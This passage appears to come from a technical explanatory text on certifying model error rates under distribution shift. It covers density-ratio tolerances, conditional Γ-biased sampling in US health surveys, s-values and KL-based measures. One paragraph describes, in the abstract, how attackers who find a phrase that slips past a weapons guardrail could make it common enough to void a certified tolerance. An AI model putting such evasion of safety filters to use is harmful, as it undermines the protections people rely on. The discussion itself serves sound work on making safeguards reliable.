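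Their experiments with other gates give an idea of the price. One gate decides whether to carry out a language model's calls to software tools. It could accept 79% of calls at a certified precision of 80%, but only 17% at 90%. Suppose a company can live with a precision of 80% and certifies 90% to be safe. The odds of error could then rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the tolerance is at least 1.5. Here that safety margin costs most of the gate's usefulness. For a gate that blocks toxic comments, the same step from 80% to 90% reduced coverage only from 100% to 97%. (These figures are averages over ten ways of splitting the data, with one model for each gate.)

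### Requests that the test could not contain

No finite Γ covers a kind of request that is absent from the distribution used for certification. Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the CLINC certification data, so their density ratio in deployment was finite. If the certification data had contained none, computing the ratio for the official test set would have meant dividing 18.18% by zero.

The test data give no basis for a guarantee about such requests. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that where new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones, the old distribution of outcomes given the input is arbitrary. The model may handle these requests well, but the certificate's worst case must count every one of them as an error.

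That suggests reporting a second number. If a share ν of deployment consists of new kinds of request, and the density ratios for the rest are at most Γ, the error rate is at most

$$\nu + (1-\nu)\,\Gamma e$$

for small e. For the company's first guardrail, with its upper bound of 2.9% and its limit of 5%, the tolerance is 1.7 if there are no new requests. If 1% of requests are new, the tolerance for the remaining 99% falls to 1.4. At about 2.2% it reaches 1, and the certificate has no room left for any other shift.

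The company can detect new kinds of requests without labels, but it needs labels to detect errors. If it looked through 300 random messages from its live traffic and found none of a new kind, it could say with 95% confidence that new kinds make up no more than 1% of that traffic. However, somebody has to decide what counts as a new kind. If messages are compared word for word, almost every long message is new, and nearly all density ratios are infinite or zero. If the company divides messages only into questions and complaints, nothing will ever be new, but the error rate within each group can change a great deal. A finer grouping moves some of the shift from the outcomes to the requests, where it is easier to see, but also makes more of the requests new.

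Without such a grouping, a sample of live traffic doesn't establish an upper limit on the distance between the two distributions. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which concerns detectors of AI-written text, adds this distance to the permitted rate of false alarms. It notes that a numerical certificate for deployment then requires a justified upper limit on the distance, and that a small sample of deployment documents does not provide one if the documents can be of any kind. Some other distances allow for new inputs that are close to old ones. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such distances, but its methods also need a known limit on the shift.

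*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests certificates on new inputs. It describes an alarm for models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions, with a certified limit on false alarms and a certified minimum for the share of failures caught in time. Each guarantee should hold in at least 90% of runs. On tasks that had appeared in the calibration data, both held in every certified run. On unseen tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of runs and the minimum for early detection in 57% to 90%, depending on the target. The certificates still held more often than those of the comparison methods.

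Attackers deliberately produce the largest density ratios. Suppose a phrase gets past the weapons guardrail every time and occurs in one in a million ordinary messages. A test of 10,000 messages would almost certainly not include it, and a clean result on that test gives a tolerance of 33. If attackers discover the phrase and use it in 1% of all traffic, it becomes 10,000 times as common. The density ratio is finite because the phrase was part of the test distribution, but no test of a practical size would have supported a tolerance that high.

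## From an online health survey to a telephone survey: separating recorded from hidden shift

The guardrail's tolerance came from a single cap on every density ratio, whatever caused the shift. Often part of a shift is visible in the records, as the second hospital's age mix was, and only the rest needs a cap. Sahoo and colleagues base a model of biased samples on this division and test it on two American health surveys.

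### Two surveys of one country

The US government started the Household Pulse Survey, an online survey, in April 2020 to track the effects of the pandemic. Few people answer it. The US Census Bureau's *Week 37 Household Pulse Survey* reports that 1,043,950 invitations in September 2021 brought 63,536 responses, a weighted response rate of 6.0%. The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System is a telephone survey, and nearly half of the people it tries to reach take part.

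Researchers who compared the online survey with government surveys from 2018 found that high scores for anxiety and depression had become three to five times as common. *Estimated Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Clinically Significant Anxiety and Depression* (Kessler, Ruhm and colleagues, 2022) used only the telephone survey and estimated that 12.4% of adults were affected in March to December 2020, almost unchanged from 12.1% in the same months of the previous three years. The online survey had more than 1.6 million respondents in 2020, so chance cannot explain the difference. If the telephone figures are right, high scores were several times as common among online respondents as among adults in general.

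Survey statisticians usually correct such a bias by weighting respondents so that their age, education and other recorded traits match the population's. Guan, Reitsma and colleagues (2025), in *Data Fusion for High-Resolution Estimation*, cite recent analyses in which this correction was not enough for online surveys. Prediction has a similar problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, compared 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular data sets and found that conditional shifts were the most common.

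### A cap on the hidden part

Let S = 1 mean that a person ends up in the sample. Sahoo and colleagues assume that for people with recorded traits x and outcome y,

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{P(S=1\mid x,y)}{P(S=1\mid x)} \le \Gamma.$$

They call this conditional Γ-biased sampling. Recorded traits can change the chance of selection by any amount, because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose 6% of people with certain recorded traits answer the online survey. At Γ = 2, the response rate among these people must be between 3% and 12% at every depression score. Hidden traits, such as distrust of the authorities, matter only if they make people with some outcomes more likely to respond than people with other outcomes.

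By Bayes' rule, the inverse of the ratio in the middle is q(y|x)/p(y|x), where p describes the survey and q the population. The model therefore caps the density ratio for the conditional shift and leaves the covariate shift free. (It still needs some respondents of every recorded kind.)

The marginal sensitivity model has the same structure, with selection into treatment in place of selection into the sample. It compares odds, because the analyst wants to know how untreated patients differ from treated ones. A survey's target is the whole population, including the people who responded, so its ratio uses probabilities instead. At a response rate of 6%, the two ratios are nearly equal.

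Replacing the denominator with P(S = 1), the overall response rate, gives unconditional Γ-biased sampling, the cap that the guardrail used. Γ usually has to be larger to cover the same shift, because it must also account for differences in recorded traits such as education. In one online survey of vaccination, for example, people without a college education were underrepresented by at least 20 percentage points.

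*Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (Lei, Sahoo and Wager, 2023) applies the conditional model to randomised trials. A trial's participants may differ from the population that will later get the treatment, so a rule for deciding whom to treat can work well in the trial but badly outside it.

### From the worst tail to a training loss

An error rate counts every mistake equally, but a prediction of a depression score can be slightly or badly wrong. Let L be the loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. Among people with the same recorded traits, the worst case gives weight Γ to the largest losses and 1/Γ to the others. If the largest losses make up a share s, the weights average 1 when

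$$\Gamma s + \frac{1-s}{\Gamma} = 1, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{1}{\Gamma+1}.$$

The tail therefore starts at quantile Γ/(Γ+1) of the losses. Writing T(x) for the average loss in the tail, the worst-case average is

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[L\mid x] + \left(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\right)T(x).$$

Dorn, Guo and Kallus's sharp bound for the catheter patients has the same form, with outcomes in place of losses. The expression reduces to the guardrail's formula when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

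Suppose two thirds of people with the same record have a loss of 1 and the other third have a loss of 10. The average loss is 4. At Γ = 2, the tail is the third with a loss of 10, so the worst case is half of 4 plus half of 10, or 7.

Training a model to minimise this worst case looks awkward, because the tail changes whenever the model's predictions change. A result from finance by Rockafellar and Uryasev solves the problem by treating the start of the tail as one more unknown, a. The training loss becomes

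$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}L + \left(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\right)a + \left(\Gamma-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\right)\max\{L-a,\,0\}.$$

A small change in a person's loss counts with weight 1/Γ if the loss is below a, and with weight Γ if it is above. The average is smallest when a is the value that a share 1/(Γ+1) of losses exceed, which is where the tail should start. At Γ = 1 the last two terms vanish, leaving ordinary training. Sahoo and colleagues train two neural networks together, one to predict the outcome and one to predict a from the recorded traits. The unconditional version uses a single a for everybody.

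A sufficiently flexible model can fit the best prediction for each kind of person separately, so the result does not depend on how common each kind is in the population. A linear model has to trade accuracy on one kind against accuracy on another, so fitting it requires weighting by the density ratios of the recorded traits. The analyst can therefore use a linear model only if the population's mix is known.

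Giving extra weight to large losses also has a drawback if some of those losses come from errors in the data. Methods that protect against corrupted records instead reduce the influence of outliers. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that an algorithm cannot simply be "robust", because protecting against one fault in the data can increase exposure to another.

### How the wrong cap reverses two predictions

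Sahoo and colleagues use a small example to show why it matters which ratio the analyst caps. Three quarters of the sample belong to group 1, where the outcome is 10 for two thirds of people and −10 for the rest. The other quarter belong to group 0, where the outcome is 4 for two thirds and −4 for the rest. The loss is squared error, so a model trained in the ordinary way predicts the group averages, 3.33 for group 1 and 1.33 for group 0.

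An analyst who worries about hidden selection should move both predictions towards zero, since the positive outcomes may be common only because those people were more likely to respond. The conditional cap does this. At a given Γ, the share of negative outcomes can rise from 1/3 to Γ/3 in each group, and the best prediction is the average in that worst case. Sahoo and colleagues' formulas give these predictions:

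| Γ | Conditional cap, group 1 | Conditional cap, group 0 | Unconditional cap, group 1 | Unconditional cap, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| 1.2 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| 1.4 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 1.48 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Under the unconditional cap, the prediction for group 0 never changes. Errors are larger in group 1, so the worst case makes everyone in group 0 rarer by the same factor, which leaves the balance of 4 and −4 unchanged. Once Γ reaches about 1.43, the model predicts a lower outcome for group 1 than for group 0, although the two groups differ only in scale and ordinary training puts group 1 higher. Much of the shift that the unconditional cap allows goes into changing the groups' sizes, and knowing that group 1 might be larger doesn't help to predict outcomes within either group.

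### One claim, two tolerances

The choice of cap also changes the tolerance of a fixed model. The sepsis classifier, for example, has an observed error rate of 3.8%. Ignoring chance variation, the claim that its error stays below 10% has a tolerance of 10/3.8, or about 2.6, under the unconditional cap.

At the second hospital, the older mix of patients alone raises the estimated error to 7.4%. If Γ limits only the part of the shift that age does not explain, the tolerance there is 10/7.4, or 1.35. This is smaller than the unconditional tolerance of 2.6, but more useful to the second hospital. Older patients are three times as common there as in the test data, so the unconditional tolerance gives the hospital no guarantee. The conditional analysis guarantees the claim as long as hidden differences change no density ratio by more than a factor of 1.35. A single unconditional cap that allowed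 for both kinds of shift would need a Γ of 3 × 1.35, or about 4, at which the worst-case error is 15%.

The tolerance also depends on how much the records contain. Suppose they included a test result that identified exactly the 38 patients the classifier gets wrong. Among patients with the same records, either all predictions would be wrong or none would. With the mix of records fixed, a hidden shift could not change the error rate, so the conditional tolerance would be unlimited. A reader who sees Γ* = 2.6 therefore needs to know which variables the analyst conditioned on.

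### The survey test

Sahoo and colleagues trained models on the online survey and tested them on the telephone survey. They used 1,121,213 online responses and 423,807 telephone responses, all from 2021. The response rate was 2% to 10% for the online survey and 44% for the telephone survey. They treated the telephone respondents as close to the true population, although more than half of the people approached for that survey did not take part.

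The outcome was the PHQ-4 score, which runs from 0 to 12 and comes from four questions about anxiety and depression. The models predicted it from 44 variables, including age, income, household size and the state's unemployment rate. The loss came from Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. For some models, the researchers also weighted the online respondents to match the telephone respondents on age, gender, education, income and race or ethnicity.

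As Γ rose from 1, the loss on the telephone survey fell and the loss on held-out online responses rose. Beyond some value of Γ, the loss on the telephone survey began to rise too. The conditional method did better on the telephone survey than the unconditional one at every Γ, for both linear models and neural networks. As the theory predicts, the weights made some difference to the linear models and little to the networks.

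The 2021 telephone survey did not ask the PHQ-4 questions, so Sahoo and colleagues imputed each respondent's score from how many of the past 30 days they reported as bad for their mental health. They learned the conversion from people in Guam, Oregon, Tennessee and Ohio who had answered both sets of questions in 2018. In those data, which cover 8,724 people, Kessler and colleagues found that the number of bad days separated high PHQ-4 scores from low ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.84.

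Imputed averages do not distort this particular loss if they are right for every kind of person, because the loss is linear in the score. But the conversion has to hold for the whole country three years later, during a pandemic. This assumes no conditional shift, which the test cannot check. If people with the same PHQ-4 score reported more or fewer bad days in 2021 than in 2018, the error would look like hidden selection and could change the best Γ.

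A second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers created the shift themselves. They predicted length of stay for 19,571 intensive care patients from 20 traits recorded in the first 24 hours. To bias the training data, they oversampled patients with common lengths of stay in one version and patients with rare lengths in the other. They then tested the models on the original mix. Raising Γ under the conditional cap again lowered the target error and raised the training error. The unconditional method lowered the target error only modestly. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that it concentrates on patients whose stays no model can predict well, and so changes little for other patients.

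### Why the error rises again

The two-group example can reproduce the fall and rise. Suppose that 40% of group 1 have the outcome −10 in the population, compared with a third in the sample. The true Γ is then 1.2, and the conditional method gives the best prediction, 2.00, at that value. The group's average squared error is 97.8 with ordinary training and 96.0 at Γ = 1.2. It returns to 97.8 at Γ = 1.4 and reaches 100 at Γ = 1.5, which is worse than ordinary training. If hidden selection had instead made −10 rarer in the population than in the sample, any Γ above 1 would have made the predictions worse.

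Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) analyse the same trade-off in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, for ambiguity sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Their upper limit on the target error has one term that shrinks as the set gets closer to the target distribution, and another that grows with the radius because the model guards against more shifts that do not happen.

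They also simulate a shop that stocks two products, where running out of the second costs more. The robust plan orders more of the second product, which helps if demand for it rises. When demand rose mainly for the first product, the robust plan did worse and worse as the assumed shift grew. A large radius therefore protects the model only if the real shift is roughly in the direction of the worst case.

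### Looking for Γ without the target outcomes

Sahoo and colleagues could see which values of Γ helped because they had scores for the telephone respondents. An analyst with only the online survey would have seen the error on online responses rise with Γ, but could not have told when to stop increasing it. Sahoo and colleagues call the choice of Γ a key limitation of their work, since the data do not determine it.

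They suggest two ways to gauge its size. An analyst with data from two hospitals can train on one, test on the other, and note which values of Γ help in each direction. This gives at best an order of magnitude for a third hospital.

The second suggestion is a form of benchmarking and needs only the population's recorded traits. The analyst treats one trait, such as income, as if it were the outcome, and calculates how much its distribution differs between the sample and the population among people who are alike in every other trait. The analyst repeats this for each trait and takes the largest value, or some quantile of the values, as Γ. This choice can matter a great deal. For the catheter patients, the median benchmark was 1.63 and the largest was 35.6. Sahoo and colleagues did not use this procedure in their experiments.

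Guan and colleagues, including Sahoo and Wager, replace the cap with an estimate. They use an exponential tilt, which assumes that among people with the same recorded traits, the log of the chance of responding changes in proportion to the outcome or a chosen function of it. Official records often give the average outcome for the whole country or a region. They look for a tilt that makes the online survey match those averages while changing the survey's distribution as little as possible, then use it to estimate the average outcome in each state.

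For COVID-19 vaccination, the correction reduced the average error of the state estimates by 84% compared with the online survey alone, and by 59% compared with the official averages alone. For Medicaid enrolment, the reductions were 75% and 25%. For enrolment in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, the online survey was already accurate to about one percentage point, and the correction made it no worse. The same survey can therefore have a large hidden shift for one outcome and almost none for another, so a Γ that suits predictions of vaccination may be far too large for predictions of SNAP enrolment.

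## Four proposals for reporting the smallest harmful shift

Sahoo and colleagues chose a Γ. An analyst who reports a tolerance instead can skip that choice but must still decide how to measure a shift. Four recent proposals are based on the smallest shift that overturns a conclusion, but they use different measures of its size, so two conclusions can be equally robust on one scale and differ widely in robustness on another.

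### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler, in *The s-value*, start from a finding with a sign, such as a positive average effect. They search for the distribution P nearest to the data's distribution P₀ at which the average of the quantity Z is zero, and report

$$s = \sup_P \left\{ e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)} : \mathbb{E}_P[Z]=0 \right\}.$$

The s-value lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift could reverse the finding, and a value of 0 means that no reweighting of the data could.

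The search covers every possible distribution, but a theorem by Donsker and Varadhan reduces it to a search for one number λ:

$$s = \inf_\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[e^{\lambda Z}\right].$$

Suppose a treatment improves a score by one point for 80% of patients and lowers it by one point for the other 20%. The expression to minimise, 0.8e^λ + 0.2e^−λ, reaches its minimum of 0.8 when e^λ is one half. In the nearest distribution with no average benefit, half the patients gain and half lose. The divergence of this distribution from the original is 0.22, and e^−0.22 is 0.8, the same as the minimum.

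Unlike a p-value, the s-value does not shrink as the sample grows. Suppose 10,000 measurements follow a bell curve with an average of 0.1 standard deviations. The p-value is below 10⁻²⁰, but for a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ the s-value is e^(−μ²/2σ²), or 0.995 here. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, give a confidence interval that covers both sources of uncertainty. When the standard deviation is 1 and the divergence is at most δ, the interval is

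$$\bar X \pm \left(\frac{z}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{2\delta}\right),$$

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. In the example the interval reaches zero at a δ of only 0.003.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler also apply the s-value to Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. A regression of y on x gives the same slope (0.5) and the same p-value (0.002) in each, although the data look very different on a graph.

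| Data set | Pattern | s-value | s-value if only the mix of x values can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points scattered around a rising line | 0.465 | 0 |
| 2 | A smooth curve that rises and then falls | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | A rising line with one outlier | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Ten points at x = 8 and one at x = 19 | 0 | 0 |

In the first set, y rises with x in a straight line on average, so a different mix of x values would leave the slope unchanged. Only a change in the relation between x and y would remove it. In the second set, the slope depends on which part of the curve the data come from, so a population with larger values of x could have a zero or negative slope.

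The 0 for the third set cannot be exact. The outlier has x = 13 and y = 12.74, and the next point has x = 14 and y = 8.84. If these two points shared all the weight, the slope would be negative, so some distribution between this one and the original has a slope of zero. The s-value is therefore at least 2/11, or about 0.18. The search for the nearest distribution is harder for regression slopes than for averages and can stop at a poor solution, so Gupta and Rothenhäusler warn that a small estimated value doesn't prove that a slope is stable.

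The 0 for the fourth set is exact, because the point at x = 19 has a higher y than all ten others, and reweighting cannot change that. But the slope depends entirely on this point and would be zero if its y were 7.0 instead of 12.5. An s-value of 0 therefore rules out only a reversal by reweighting, and a single wrong measurement could still invalidate the finding.

### Shifts in one variable

The last column of the table shows a directional s-value. It allows the distribution of a chosen variable E to change but keeps the distribution of everything else the same among people with the same E. The calculation replaces each person's Z with the average Z among people who share their value of E. For example, if a treatment helps both men and women on average, no change in the proportion of men can reverse the benefit, so the directional s-value for sex is 0.

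Gupta and Rothenhäusler apply this version to a 1970s American employment programme that randomly assigned 722 people to receive help finding work or not. They estimate that the programme raised later earnings by $820 on average.

| Variable whose distribution can change | Directional s-value |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.97 |
| Earnings before the programme | 0.96 |
| Education (years) | 0.91 |
| Hispanic | 0.54 |
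| Black | 0.52 |
| Married | 0 |
| No high school degree | 0 |

A fairly small change in the participants' ages could therefore remove the average benefit, but no change in the proportion who are married could. The high values need some caution because the estimates are noisy. The $820 estimate has a standard error of $492, so the data barely establish that the effect is positive even without any shift. Estimates for separate age groups are noisier still, and noise that spreads them out moves the s-value towards 1.

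The ranking can help decide which data to collect. A city that wants to know whether the programme would work there could look up the ages, education and past earnings of its job seekers and reweight the old results to match. Gupta and Rothenhäusler tested this by splitting the experiment into two groups with different backgrounds. The estimated effect was $1,637 in one and −$848 in the other. They trained on the second group plus 5% to 30% of the first, then predicted the effect for the rest of the first group. Reweighting by the three most sensitive variables brought the prediction closer to the truth, and adding the other four helped little.

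### A limit on the average loss

Namkoong and colleagues replace the sign of a finding with a limit on the average loss. Their measure, which the hospital example introduced, is the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence at which the average of a cost R reaches a threshold y. If y is above the current average, the same theorem gives

$$I_y(P) = \sup_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda y - \log \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\lambda R}\right]\right\}.$$

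For the company's guardrail, the cost is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. If the error rate is 2% and the limit is 5%, the nearest harmful distribution makes errors 2.5 times as common and leaves everything else in proportion. The tolerance is

$$0.05\,\log\frac{0.05}{0.02} + 0.95\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.98} = 0.016 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural.

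This tolerance is difficult to estimate when the losses that matter are rare. Suppose one decision in 10,000 costs $1,000 and the rest cost nothing, so the average cost is 10 cents. The average reaches the $1 limit if the expensive cases become ten times as common, which requires a divergence of only 0.0014 nats. A sample of 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of containing no expensive case. The estimated tolerance is then infinite, because no reweighting of free decisions can produce a cost. If the sample contains one expensive case, its average cost is already $1 and the estimated tolerance is zero.

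This happens because the formula averages e^(λR), in which a few large losses can outweigh all the others, and λ grows as the threshold moves away from the current average. A sample of n points gives little information about losses that occur less than once in n draws. Namkoong and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any method, so even the best estimator needs more data to evaluate stability against a large deterioration than against a small one.

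The difficulty is smaller for error rates, because the loss is never more than 1. The company can use the upper confidence bound of 2.9% in place of the observed 2%, as it did for the density ratio. The tolerance then falls from 0.016 to about 0.0065 nats. If losses have no known maximum, the company can't compute such a bound without further assumptions.

### Paying to alter cases as well as reweight them

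Both measures only reweight cases that the data contain. A request of a kind that never appeared in the test has no weight to increase, and the same is true of a sensor reading that was slightly wrong. Blanchet and colleagues therefore let the analyst alter cases too, and put a price on each operation. Moving a case from input x̂ to input x and changing its weight from 1 to w costs

$$\theta_1\, w\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \theta_2\,(w\log w - w + 1).$$

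The weights must average 1. The tolerance is the lowest average cost at which the model's weighted loss reaches the chosen threshold.

If θ₁ is infinite, inputs cannot be altered and the size of a shift is θ₂ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the criterion reduces to the previous two. If θ₂ is infinite, the analyst can alter inputs but not reweight them. When both are finite, the smallest harmful shift usually combines alteration and reweighting. In a toy example with 200 points, reweighting alone put most of the weight on a few points near the model's decision boundary, while alteration alone moved many points a long way. The combination made moderate changes of both kinds.

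Suppose the coefficients on reweighting and on altering inputs are both 1 for the guardrail. Raising its error rate from 2% to 5% by reweighting takes a shift of size 0.016. If 3% of messages lie close enough to the boundary that a squared change of 0.1 would turn a correct decision into an error, altering them takes a shift of size 0.03 × 0.1, or 0.003, so the tolerance is at most 0.003. But if the company measured its inputs in units a tenth as large, every squared distance would be 100 times as large, and altering the same messages would take a shift of size 0.3. The tolerance therefore depends on the units of the inputs as well as on the two coefficients.

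The formula is the same kind as before, except that it replaces each case's own loss with the highest loss reachable by altering the case, minus a penalty for the alteration. For some simple models, a standard solver can find the exact answer. For neural networks, the analyst has to search for the worst alteration step by step. If the search misses that alteration, the reported tolerance is too high.

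Blanchet and colleagues tested the criterion on census data from California, using neural networks that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which alters the training inputs to make them harder, and with a third method that gives more weight to people with large losses. Both special methods produced higher tolerances than ordinary training. The adversarially trained network had the highest tolerance when the criterion put a small penalty on altering inputs, and the third network did when the penalty on reweighting was small. A company choosing between them would therefore have to decide which kind of shift it expected.

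They also let only one input change at a time, to see which inputs a model depends on most. The income models were notably sensitive to the variable that records whether a person is American Indian. The network's accuracy was 82% overall but 72% for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. Adversarial training raised this lowest accuracy more when it altered only the American Indian variable than when it altered all the racial variables.

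The estimates varied more from sample to sample when the penalty for altering inputs was very large, which fits Namkoong and colleagues' result about reweighting.

The criterion assigns a finite size to a shift toward inputs that were absent from the test, which no density ratio can do. However, its standard form assigns an infinite size to any change in outcomes, so it assumes that an altered input still has the same correct answer. That is reasonable for a small measurement error but not for a new kind of request. The standard form also would not cover a mistake in a recorded outcome, such as an error in the y of 12.5 that creates the slope in Anscombe's fourth data set.

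### Carrying a trial's result to a new population

Asiaee and colleagues make the fourth proposal. They cap density ratios at Λ, which limits how far outcomes can differ between a trial and a new population. The tolerance Λ* is the smallest Λ at which the range of possible average effects includes zero.

The algorithm that reweighted the guardrail's errors now runs separately in each group of the trial. Suppose five treated patients improved by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, and five untreated patients by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The averages are 6 and 3, so the effect is 3 points. If the recorded traits need no correction, each patient starts with a weight of 0.2. At Λ = 2, the steps for the lowest possible effect are as follows:

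1. Give every patient the lowest permitted weight, 0.1. In each group this uses half of the total weight and leaves 0.5.
2. In the treated group, start with the worst outcome. The patient who improved by 2 points can take another 0.3, up to the limit of 0.4. The next patient takes the remaining 0.2. The weighted average falls from 6 to 4.4.
3. In the untreated group, start with the best outcome instead. The weighted average rises from 3 to 3.8.
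4. Subtract. The lowest possible effect is 0.6 points.

The benefit therefore survives at Λ = 2. Repeating the steps at larger values gives a tolerance Λ* of about 2.45.

In this worst case, people in the new population do worse than trial participants when treated and better when untreated. If the new population were simply sicker, both averages would probably fall. With the same shift towards worse outcomes in both groups, the effect at Λ = 2 would still be 2.2 points.

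Someone who suspects a particular cause of the shift can sometimes work out a limit on Λ. Asiaee and colleagues mention a gene that affects how patients respond to a blood pressure drug, carried by 15% of trial participants and 25% of the target population. Carriers are therefore 1.67 times as common in the target population as in the trial, and non-carriers 0.88 times as common. If the gene is the only difference, every outcome's density ratio must lie between these two numbers. A tolerance of 2.45 would be well above the largest shift the gene could cause.

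When recorded traits predict the outcome, the algorithm reports a lower Λ* than the definition implies. The definition requires the weights to average 1 among patients with the same traits, but the algorithm only requires them to average 1 across the whole treatment group. It therefore also allows the mix of traits to change again after the analyst has corrected for it, which widens the range. Dorn and Guo criticised similarly loose bounds.

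### An interval in the wrong place

Asiaee and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated trials in which a hidden trait was more common in one population than in the other. Each run had 500 trial participants and 1,000 people from the target population. The table shows how often the interval contained the true effect.

| Λ | Intervals that contained the true effect | Average width |
|---|---|---|
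| 1 | Almost none | 0 |
| 1.4 | 97.6% | 1.36 |
| 1.5 | 99.3% | 1.63 |
| 2 | 100% | 2.76 |

They attribute the result at Λ = 1 to the hidden shift, but the interval there is a single number, which would almost never equal the true effect exactly even if the populations were identical. Their comparison with an ordinary confidence interval, which allows for chance but not for the shift, is a better test. With 200 trial participants, this interval contained the true effect about half the time. With 5,000, it did so less than 10% of the time, because the extra data made it narrower without moving it closer to the true effect.

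An interval can thus miss the truth for two reasons. If Λ is too small, the true population may lie outside the set that the analysis allows for, and a larger trial doesn't help. Even if Λ is large enough, the interval can miss because the estimated bounds are noisy, but a larger trial reduces that noise. Widely scattered results from small trials may reflect noise, while precise results that disagree with each other point to a shift.

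An actual shift rarely takes the worst possible form, so the 97.6% at Λ = 1.4 does not show that the true density ratios were below 1.4. The figure also comes from one simulated population, so 1.4 may not be enough elsewhere. The method does not yet have confidence intervals for the bounds, so a reported Λ* does not account for chance variation.

### Comparing the scales

The guardrail's tolerance is 2.5 as a density ratio and 0.016 as a Kullback-Leibler divergence. Both numbers describe an error rate that rises from 2% to 5%, although the first looks large and the second tiny. The same translation works for other examples, including the sepsis classifier and the two scheduling programs that delayed patients.

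| Conclusion | Smallest change that overturns it | Percentage points | Density ratio | Divergence (nats) | e^(−divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail's error rate stays below 5% | Errors rise from 2% to 5% | 3 | 2.5 | 0.016 | 0.98 |
| Treatment helps on average | Share of patients harmed rises from 20% to 50% | 30 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis classifier's error rate stays below 10% | Errors rise from 3.8% to 10% | 6.2 | 2.6 | 0.037 | 0.96 |
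| Average delay stays under 15 minutes, first program | Delayed patients rise from 5% to 10% | 5 | 2 | 0.021 | 0.98 |
| Average delay stays under 15 minutes, second program | Delayed patients rise from 50% to 75% | 25 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

The two scheduling programs are equally robust by the density ratio, but the second looks six times as robust as the first by the divergence. Neither measure is wrong, and they differ because the divergence averages over all cases. Doubling the frequency of a rare case therefore raises the divergence only slightly, as with the rare trait that multiplied the odds of treatment by 10.

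For this reason, harmless changes can easily exceed a tolerance based on divergence. If the share of the guardrail's messages that arrive at weekends rises from 50% to 59%, the divergence is also 0.016, although the density ratios stay within a factor of 1.22. The second hospital's older mix of patients has a density ratio of 3 and a divergence of 0.38. The density ratio is only slightly beyond the sepsis classifier's tolerance, but the divergence is ten times the tolerance, even though the estimated error at that hospital stays within the limit.

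Density ratios have the opposite weakness when outcomes can take extreme values. If a bell curve moves by a fifth of a standard deviation, the divergence is 0.02. For the same shift, the cap on density ratios must be about 1.9 if outcomes stay within three standard deviations of the average, and about 2.8 if they can reach five. If outcomes are unbounded, no finite cap is large enough. Asiaee and colleagues therefore assume bounded outcomes, and suggest trimming extreme values when this assumption fails.

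The percentage points in the table equal the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move. This measure is the easiest to picture, but it gives no useful tolerance for averages of unbounded quantities. The tolerance would always be zero, because moving even a tiny share of the probability to a sufficiently extreme value can bring any average to zero.

Converting the divergence into an s-value gives the scale fixed ends but doesn't make it easier to judge. Gupta and Rothenhäusler chose the conversion partly because large divergences are hard to estimate, and it compresses them near 0. It also puts small divergences close together near 1, where the guardrail and the first scheduling program both score 0.98. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, also prefers a bounded scale for applying trial results to new populations,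 and divides the possible bias into three parameters with fixed limits. A reader then knows the worst conceivable value but still needs to know where real populations fall. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann recommend comparing an s-value with the divergences between real data sets of the same kind, such as surveys from different countries.

### Simulated consumers

A sensitivity parameter can also use the units of the outcome. Some companies ask language models to answer surveys in the role of customers, which is cheaper than asking customers. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, separate two ways in which this can go wrong. The simulated panel may contain the wrong mix of people, which is a covariate shift, or it may answer differently from real people with the same profile, which is a conditional shift. For the second, they suggest a sensitivity analysis that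 they describe as similar to Rosenbaum's:

$$\sup_x \left|\mu_{\text{real}}(x)-\mu_{\text{simulated}}(x)\right| \le \Gamma,$$

where μ(x) is the average answer among people with profile x.

This Γ is a difference between averages, so a value of 0, rather than 1, means no violation. In the paper's example, a simulated panel predicts that a promotion will raise purchases by three percentage points. If the conditional shift could move the estimate by five points in either direction, the promotion might lower purchases by two points. The tolerance is three points, which a marketing manager can understand without training in statistics.

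The manager still has to know which average Γ refers to. If the panel simulates purchases both with and without the promotion, each average can be wrong by Γ, and the errors can go in opposite directions. The difference between the averages can then be wrong by 2Γ, so the tolerance is only 1.5 points. The same doubling occurs in the worst case for a trial, where the treated and untreated groups shift in opposite directions.

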